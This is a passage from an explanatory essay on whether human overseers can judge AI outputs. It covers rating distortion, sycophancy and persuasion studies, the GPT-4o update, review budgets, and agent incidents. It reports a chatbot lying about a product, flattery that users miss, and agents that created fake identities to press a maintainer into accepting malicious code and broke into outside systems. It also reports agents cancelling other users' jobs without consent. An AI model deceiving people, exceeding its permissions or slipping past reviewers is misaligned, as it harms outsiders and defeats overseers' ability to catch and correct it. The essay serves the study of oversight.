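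These discoveries are weaker evidence against human oversight than they may seem. The flaws were in systems designed by people, and the overseers at Anthropic and OpenAI had to judge a model's explanation of how to attack those systems. The attacks were new, but anyone who understands what encryption is for can see that a way to break it is dangerous. The companies promptly reported what they had found. New knowledge can thus be easy to recognize as dangerous, as long as its harmful use is clear from the answer. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is more troubling because its use against lattices was not clear from the answer.

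### Whether lists can keep up

Lay raters mostly don't need to be experts when the knowledge is something specialists already understand. Specialists can label dangerous requests and write lists of restricted topics, and then lay raters or models can apply them.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 AI models and found one high-risk theme that nearly all of them handled badly. Most answered every request in it, although the experts had agreed that models should refuse them all. The researchers have not named the theme publicly, but developers can fix a gap like this once they know about it. A model can also get better at refusing risky requests without becoming much less useful. When the researchers retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after a few weeks, it refused 73.5% of the risky requests, up from 45.5%, and still answered almost all of the safe ones.

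Having a list doesn't mean developers will follow it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gave BioTIER results for 13 models, and ten refused at most 35.9% of the requests they should have refused. But this is a failure to use expert judgment, and is weak evidence about the limits of that judgment.

Lists are less useful for judging knowledge that nobody has listed. The rules in RefusalBench can label a protein only if it comes from an already annotated database. Marshall and colleagues expect to revise their own categories as new risks emerge, and warn that if all developers used the same safeguards, they could have the same blind spots.

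A list can cover some future discoveries if it describes the purpose of the knowledge rather than particular methods. Nobody could have listed the HAWK attack before July 2026, but a rule against helping people develop new attacks on encryption would have covered it. Anthropic and OpenAI are now strengthening safeguards of this kind for widely used cryptography. A similar rule in biology might cover a new way to make a disease more contagious even if no expert had thought of it.

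Such a rule works only if the overseer can see that an answer falls under it. A rule against attacks on encryption wouldn't have covered a proof about a logic problem. Developers could extend the rule to all mathematics that might someday affect encryption, but they would block a lot of harmless work, as some filters already do in biology.

AI companies can also show new results to specialists before releasing them, as Anthropic did with the lattice attack. CIRG wants companies to go further and share what their models tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. That would help specialists estimate what a stronger model might find next.

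Cryptography is unusually well suited to this approach. A computer can check the proofs, and experts can estimate how much computation an attack would take without carrying it out. But if an AI proposed a new way to alter a virus, biologists might be unable to tell how dangerous the altered virus would be without an experiment that nobody should run.

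## Studies of users: do people notice manipulation?

An overseer who is being manipulated may not realize that their judgment is unreliable, because the answer they are judging can also change their mind. Biologists who can't judge an altered virus, by contrast, at least know that they lack information. Overseers are often ordinary users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings developers use in training and testing. Researchers have used experiments and chat records to study how well these users judge answers.

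### How an answer can distort its own rating

Someone who rates advice before acting on it is predicting how well it will work out, and that prediction may rest largely on the advice itself. If a chatbot exaggerates a product's good points, the customer expects to be happy with the product and rates the chatbot highly, so training on such ratings rewards exaggeration.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal version of this argument. A person's utility, U, measures how well things go for them after the conversation:

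U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Each r is how good or bad one step turns out to be, N is how far ahead we look, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Nobody knows U at the time of rating, so the rater has to rely on an expectation. There are two ways to form one:

- **Foresight value:** the U that the person expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
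- **Hindsight value:** the U that a separate "world model" expects, where the world model predicts outcomes without reading the chatbot's answer.

The answer still affects the hindsight value by changing what the person does, such as which product they buy, but it can't change the prediction of how the purchase turns out.

In one of the paper's test cases, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have 8K resolution, and option B's ($1,010) is unspecified. A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

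To put numbers on this, suppose that an 8K television is worth $2,000 to the customer and any other television is worth $500. Suppose also that one in ten televisions like B turns out to have 8K resolution, and that the customer believes whatever the chatbot says. (All these figures are invented.)

| Chatbot's answer | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 8K and is cheapest | B | 2,000 − 1,010 = $990 | 0.1 × 990 + 0.9 × (500 − 1,010) = −$360 |
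| C is the cheapest known to have 8K | C | 2,000 − 1,438 = $562 | $562 |

A customer who rates the conversation before the television arrives will prefer the lie. The honest answer has the higher hindsight value, even if the world model isn't very accurate. It would still score higher if the model put the chance that B has 8K resolution at 70%. The chatbot also can't gain by trying to mislead the world model, because the model never receives its answers.

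### Training on immediate and delayed ratings

Liang and colleagues tested this by training two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, either immediately or after a simulation showed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

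The researchers scored true utility as −1 if the customer bought something unsuitable, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable option. As they trained the shopping models on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. In the most extreme case, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility was −0.71, so customers were worse off than if they had bought nothing. Trained on hindsight ratings instead, the same model scored only 0.41 on satisfaction but 0.18 on true utility.

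The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with help from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the model, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the model again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
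| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so they evidently didn't notice that one was misleading them. Their judgment became much better once they learned one fact about the product. This supports the idea that timing can matter more than expertise.

The human participants only tested the finished models, and all the raters in training were simulated. To check the simulated customer, Liang and colleagues gave ten of its training scenarios to people, with 30 people judging each one. The simulated customer agreed with the majority every time, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals. Shopping for a product with a required feature is also unusually easy to judge in hindsight. Advice about whether to leave a husband is much harder to judge,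 because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

Hindsight training also failed in a case where a customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, but the model mentioned only A, so the customer overpaid by $180. The simulated outcome covered only the product the customer bought, so a rater who never heard about B would have no reason to regret the purchase. With hindsight, raters can spot a false claim about the chosen option more easily than a missing alternative.

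Before this experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human feedback could make errors in a model's answers harder for raters to see. Later work, including that of Liang and colleagues, looked more at what happens to people after they accept an answer.

### What users' conversations show

Most chatbot conversations can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so researchers have to look for signs of harm in the text. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, replace their moral judgments, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

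Severe potential to distort reality appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Severe cases of the other two kinds were even rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

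Even low rates add up. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them is 76,000.

But the potential for harm doesn't prove that harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which may lead to harm or to good treatment. If a user asks Claude for a breakup message and sends it unchanged, it might express exactly what the user feels. The researchers can't see what the user values or, usually, what the user did next.

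They therefore searched separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures probably miss many cases, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The classifiers also make mistakes, although over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

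Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't prove that users preferred the harmful parts, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody saw an alternative answer.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often with apparent regret, but still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People can penalize a chatbot for a message they wish they hadn't sent, but a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot was right.

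Sharma and colleagues tested whether training on human preferences would make disempowering answers more common. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer from samples of increasing size. It sometimes picked a disempowering answer when a better one was available, but the overall rate of disempowering answers changed little as the samples grew. The prompts were artificial and the classifier that graded the answers was noisy, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

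### Persuasion people didn't ask for

Chat records can't show whether a chatbot caused a change in someone's beliefs. Randomized trials can, and many have found that chatbots are persuasive. The largest trial discussed here, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

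That is bad for users but gives overseers something to check. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, which no user could do during a conversation.

In most such trials, participants have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something much closer to the slow manipulation that worries people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

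Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the proposal, hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The one-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

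The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

More exposure didn't seem to make the persuasion more effective either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. People with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the lowest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of an effect building up. This is good evidence against the idea that small nudges inevitably accumulate, at least over eight weeks.

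On average, users of the persuasive chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher than other users rated theirs on a five-point question about whether it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it about as much and sent it about as many messages. A difference of 0.13 points is detectable in a survey of 2,000 people, but it doesn't suggest that the typical user noticed the persuasion.

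A determined company could probably do better at hidden persuasion than Velez and colleagues, who gave their chatbot a deliberately restrained instruction and didn't train it to be persuasive. Their participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. However, the researchers point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. An auditor could regularly ask the same questions and look for changes in the answers, even if no single user could recognize the slant.

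### Flattery and attachment

The chatbot in that experiment argued against people's views. People may find manipulation harder to notice when a chatbot agrees with them. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated their chatbot's answers 9% higher. Participants described the two chatbots as objective or fair about equally often, so they apparently didn't recognize the flattery.

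These percentages may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. The researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behavior as unjustified, so users' reactions to criticism could explain some of the difference. Also, no one knew who was at fault in these private conflicts.

In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one), but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it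 understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

A drop of 0.19 points is small, and we don't know whether it would last. But it is a good example of a harm that is very hard to judge from individual answers. The conversations may all look kind and sensible, and the user may enjoy them. The researchers could detect the effect only by comparing hundreds of people who had used different chatbots.

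Users' judgments can also depend on when they are asked. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the model and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

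Users' attachment didn't fade in the same way. They reported feeling about 6 points sadder on average when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would overestimate how much people would keep liking the model and would miss the growing attachment.

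Short tests can also miss changes that have little to do with a model's design. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Only some versions of the chatbot had personal details about the user. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalization.

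### The GPT-4o update

These problems reached ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

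OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

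Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though they hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users' approval had therefore helped produce the behavior and then helped it pass review. This is a real case of selection for passing review, although OpenAI didn't specify in its account how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

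### Who judges, and when

People who trust human judgment can reasonably reply that researchers recognized the harmful patterns once they looked, and that OpenAI's staff recognized the sycophancy within days. Perhaps people can judge manipulation, and developers have been asking the wrong people at the wrong time.

The GPT-4o case fits this reply well, because people didn't need new science to see that a chatbot shouldn't encourage someone's worst impulses. Experienced testers had some sense of the problem before release, and OpenAI could have given them more time, a specific test for sycophancy and the authority to delay the launch. It has since promised to treat such behavior as a possible reason to block a release.

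In the persecution cases, too, a user who feels persecuted is badly placed to judge an answer that confirms the feeling, but almost any calm stranger who read the conversation would be worried. The stranger only needs to be unaffected by the conversation, not to know more than the model. A developer could hire people to make such judgments, or train a classifier to imitate them, as Sharma and colleagues in effect did.

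But the reply holds only if researchers have noticed the harms that matter. Liang and colleagues had a table showing which televisions had 8K resolution, and Velez and colleagues had written the secret instruction themselves. Like the datasets of harm labels, these studies leave out any type of manipulation that no researcher has thought of.

The reply also requires a broader idea of what a judge does. No expert could have predicted the drop in social satisfaction in the three-week trial by reading one of the conversations. People can still oversee such effects by running experiments on a model before releasing it widely, but this is slower and more expensive than asking someone to rate answers. A trial's result is also hard to use in training, because it applies to a model's behavior over weeks and doesn't show which of its thousands of answers caused the harm.

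### Harms that take years or affect society

Simulated hindsight might get around the delay, since a world model can predict consequences before they happen. In the bromism case, a simulator that had basic toxicology data and predicted that the user would eat sodium bromide could have simulated three months of harm in seconds and shown the rater that the man would end up in hospital.

For longer delays, the mathematics is less encouraging. Liang and colleagues prove that looking N steps ahead can misstate the difference in utility between two policies by at most

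γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results of a single step. Over an unlimited future, the difference could be at most (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), so the possible error is a fraction γ^(N+1) of that maximum. The error shrinks to nothing as N grows, and the researchers take this as support for using hindsight.

How fast the possible error shrinks depends on γ. Suppose each step is a year and a person gives each year 5% less weight than the one before, so γ is 0.95. A simulation of the first ten years leaves a possible error of 0.95^10, or about 60% of the maximum. Reducing it to 1% requires simulating about 90 years. The real error will be much smaller than this worst case if most of the harm appears early, but the guarantee is weak for harms that take decades to appear.

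It also covers only the error from stopping too soon, not the error from simulating the wrong future. In the shopping experiments, the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution. No table records how a childhood spent confiding in chatbots affects a person's marriage at 35. If a harm is missing from the world model, the simulation will leave it out and the rater will approve the answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes over long periods will need more adaptable kinds of simulation.

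Developers could wait for real outcomes instead. Kirk and colleagues saw the appeal of a relationship-seeking model fade within four weeks. Waiting ten years would give much better evidence, but by then hundreds of millions of people might have used the model, and its developer would have replaced it long before.

Hindsight also fails when the harm changes the person who must judge it. The formula for utility assumes that a person's underlying preferences stay fixed. But a chatbot may slowly talk someone into contempt for their friends, and that person may look back and feel grateful. Sharma and colleagues identified users who had acted on distorted beliefs, and most of them still held those beliefs. An outsider could judge such cases, but would have to decide whether the user had been manipulated or had sincerely changed their mind.

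Harm to society is even harder to judge, because the formula measures only one person's utility. Suppose a chatbot changes one vote in a hundred. Ninety-nine users are unaffected, and the hundredth may be happy with their vote. A rater who looks at each user's future separately will find nothing to object to, even if the changed votes decide a close election. To catch this, the rater would have to compare whole electorates with and without the chatbot, and judge the result without favoring their own party.

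Overseers can avoid some of these predictions by judging the act instead of the outcome. Most people would object to a company secretly instructing its chatbot to argue against users' political views, even if it changed no votes. Judging the act doesn't work for gradual effects that nobody intended, such as millions of people finding their friends slightly less satisfying, because there is no secret instruction to object to.

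## Records of AI agents: can reviewers see side effects?

A chatbot usually does harm only through what a reader does with its answer. An AI agent can send emails, delete files or book flights itself, so it can cause side effects before anyone reads its output. But its transcript lists the commands it ran and the messages it sent, which gives a reviewer much more evidence than a chatbot conversation with a user who never reports what happened afterward.

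### From answers to actions

These records are harder to judge than answers, partly because they are long. An agent that fixes a bug may take hundreds of steps, and one of them may change a setting that nobody asked it to change. A reviewer who only checks that the bug is gone will miss the change.

Some side effects of an agent's actions don't appear in the transcript. For example, the transcript might show that the agent deleted a folder called "old_backups", but not that the payroll department still used it.

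Sometimes no single action is harmful, but the combination is. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a clear example. Agents in groups of nine each chose which service to send a request to, and the group did well only if it spread its requests sensibly. Each agent received a number with its prompt. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others they got different ones. The two conditions used the same full set of numbers and prompts, and in two of the models the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both. Yet the groups with different numbers did markedly better. A reviewer who read all 216 decisions one at a time would have seen almost no difference between the conditions.

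Burns and colleagues, who used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors, gave a well-known example of work too large to review. They imagined an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted and was safe to run, or whether the assistant was answering questions about it honestly.

People would fail to check every interaction in a large program for lack of time, even if each one were easy to understand. At an illustrative 400 lines an hour, one person could read a million-line program in 2,500 hours, a little over a year of full-time work. Checking how the parts interact would take far longer. If the program has 10,000 functions, there are about 50 million pairs of them, and at a minute per pair one person would need more than 400 years of full-time work.

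### The review budget

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that this kind of problem is the central one for scalable oversight. He expected AIs to take so many actions that people wouldn't have time to investigate them all, even though they could eventually understand any one of them. People would therefore need ways to reach good judgments in much less time. Researchers usually describe the field in terms of an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that people can't understand. Shlegeris agreed that such cases are part of the reason for the research, but he thought they were less important.

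Shlegeris starts from the fact that a developer with many actions to oversee has to decide how much labor to spend on each. This budget determines how subtle a problem reviewers can catch, and it will be far smaller than the budget of the whole AI project. He also expects much of the risk to come from the first models powerful enough to transform the world, which may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that reviewers would miss a dangerous action by such a model if they spent the project's entire budget on it, but very plausible that they would miss it on a realistic budget for a single action.

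In the discussion of his post, a commenter asked what it would mean to understand a single action, such as an AI turning left in a maze, and how anyone could judge the turn without knowing the whole route. The reply was that nobody needs to judge the turn, because the reviewer can look at where the AI ended up and how long it took, and the route probably has no harmful side effects. But when an agent submits a change to a company's software, the reviewer has to know what the change was for, understand the code around it and check that it doesn't open a security hole. They need to know how good the fix is, but not what the best possible fix would be.

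Shlegeris separates the cost of review from its speed. A company might have enough reviewers and still get their verdicts too late, leaving its agents idle while they wait for approval. Slow verdicts also make some kinds of training less effective.

An example shows how quickly the budget runs out. Its numbers are mostly invented, but the task length is real. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

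Suppose a company has 200 agents. Each attempts two 27-hour tasks a day and takes 500 actions on each task, so together they attempt 400 tasks and take 200,000 actions a day. Reviewers work eight hours a day.

| What reviewers check | Number per day | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200,000 | 3 minutes | 1,250 |
| Every finished task | 400 | 2 hours | 100 |
| A random 5% of finished tasks | 20 | 2 hours | 5 |

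Checking every action takes 25 hours per task, which saves the company little time because a person could do the work in 27. Checking only finished tasks is faster, but each reviewer has just two hours to assess those 27 hours of work. Checking a random sample takes little time but misses nearly all rare problems. If one task in 1,000 does serious harm, that happens every two or three days, and reviewers will catch a case about every 50 days even if they judge every sampled task correctly.

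Kinniment and colleagues also found that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. If the number of actions grew in proportion, the company would need 12,500 people to check them all.

The lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. However, ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put today's requirement between about 540 and 2,900 reviewers, and most companies couldn't afford even the low end.

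The reviewers can understand everything in this example. Greater expertise wouldn't help them much, but adding reviewers would, and so would a tool that picked out the few actions most worth reading. When the limit is competence, greater expertise helps and adding reviewers doesn't. For example, hiring ten times as many biologists won't help if none of them can tell how dangerous an altered virus is.

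Shlegeris says this difference stops mattering in practice once an action is so subtle that understanding it would cost more than the entire AI project, even if people could have understood it with unlimited money. For a small company, 400 years of checking pairs of functions would already cost more than the project.

His argument poses a problem for both sides of the debate about harmlessness. It suggests that people may be able to recognize most harms for some time yet. But if nobody has time to look, it doesn't follow that harmlessness needs little research on oversight, as people who trust human competence often conclude.

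### What agents did during a security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes how some of them took action against real people and organizations instead. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which was normal for this kind of test.

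In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions led to real-world harm.

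The behavior began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

People therefore recognized the problem almost as soon as they looked, but by then it had been going on for up to three days. It takes no special expertise to see that inventing people to push malicious code is wrong, and an agent that rejected deception outright would not have needed to predict the consequences to refuse. The incident is good evidence that reviewers can recognize fairly sophisticated misconduct, but not that they will do so in time. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

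Part of the behavior would have been hard to understand from a single transcript. One agent left public messages that explained how to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used those accounts. A reviewer with only a later transcript would have seen an agent use an account that someone else had set up.

The institute thinks the agents behaved this way because they were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. The technical report suggested that clearer instructions might have prevented the behavior. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier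 AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), agreed that a better prompt might have prevented this case, but said "there's no way to do this universally".

These were unusual conditions, and investigators couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. But the problem extends beyond one model. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

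### Searching the records afterward

In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. They were in fact connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases.

The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found more transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up no other cases of similar or worse severity.

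At five minutes each, reviewing those 9.2 million transcripts would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work. Claude made the search practical, which is what Shlegeris wants from scalable oversight. But people can check only a small fraction of its verdicts, so the reassuring result depends heavily on the judgment of a model from the same family as the agents. If the reviewer and the agents share blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the search could miss the cases that matter.

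All evidence of this kind is also biased, because an incident enters the record only when someone recognizes it. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behavior that may have gone unnoticed. The auditors can find deception that nobody had time to read about, but not a side effect that they wouldn't recognize as harmful.

Companies must nevertheless judge how dangerous their agents are overall. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend. In October, three METR researchers examined this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit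 to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

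If the risk is low because models can't yet do much damage, it may rise as they improve, and reviewers will have to catch more of what agents do. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how well current oversight would work as models improve and what could weaken it.

### Harm from teams of agents

Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so a reviewer may have a dozen transcripts to read for one piece of work. The result can be harmful even if every agent seems to do its job properly.

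Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. If the program treats n of the 100 test patients, the average cost in dollars is

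(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n.

The budget therefore covers 14 patients. But 28 of the patients have sepsis, and catching 95% of them means treating at least 27, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests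 of the same team on another task.

The sepsis teams did worse largely because each programmer was responsible for only one part of the program. Team members were less likely to run the whole program on patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed cases, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted statistically for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

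Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it.

A person who read one programmer's transcript would probably find competent work on the assigned part. But humans can still judge this harm, since anyone could run the finished program on the test patients and count the cases it missed. The results also depend on treating the single agent's choice as the right one, although the two goals could not be reconciled.

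In that experiment, all the agents shared the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where the users had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared teams of agents with a single agent that served everyone.

The teams generally did worse than the single agent. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. At the fully booked clinic, agents had to move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients. When the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70% of urgent patients and the single agent with 85%.

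Many of the clinic's failures would look reasonable in a transcript. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's routine appointment, and the patient missed the deadline. By the end, at least one agent on the team usually had all the facts showing that the case was urgent. When the researchers told agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and finish booking before ending the call, success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

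Reviewers who judge only the overall result can also miss harm. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session. Sessions with this interference usually had better overall results, so a manager who looked only at those results would have favored these sessions. A Claude model decided whether the other users had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its decisions against human judgments.

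### Limiting what agents can do

Perhaps reviewers don't need to see every side effect if agents can't cause many. A developer can restrict an agent's permissions, for example by denying it internet access, confine it to a narrow task, and make sure people can undo what it does.

This could greatly reduce review. Suppose 99% of the 200,000 daily actions in the earlier example take place in an isolated copy of the company's software, where mistakes are easy to undo. People then need to approve only the other 2,000 before they take effect. At three minutes each, that takes 13 reviewers instead of 1,250.

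The UK institute has drawn a similar lesson from its incident. It is adding finer controls on network access to its cybersecurity tests, and will give agents internet access only when someone has justified it. It argues that containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries.

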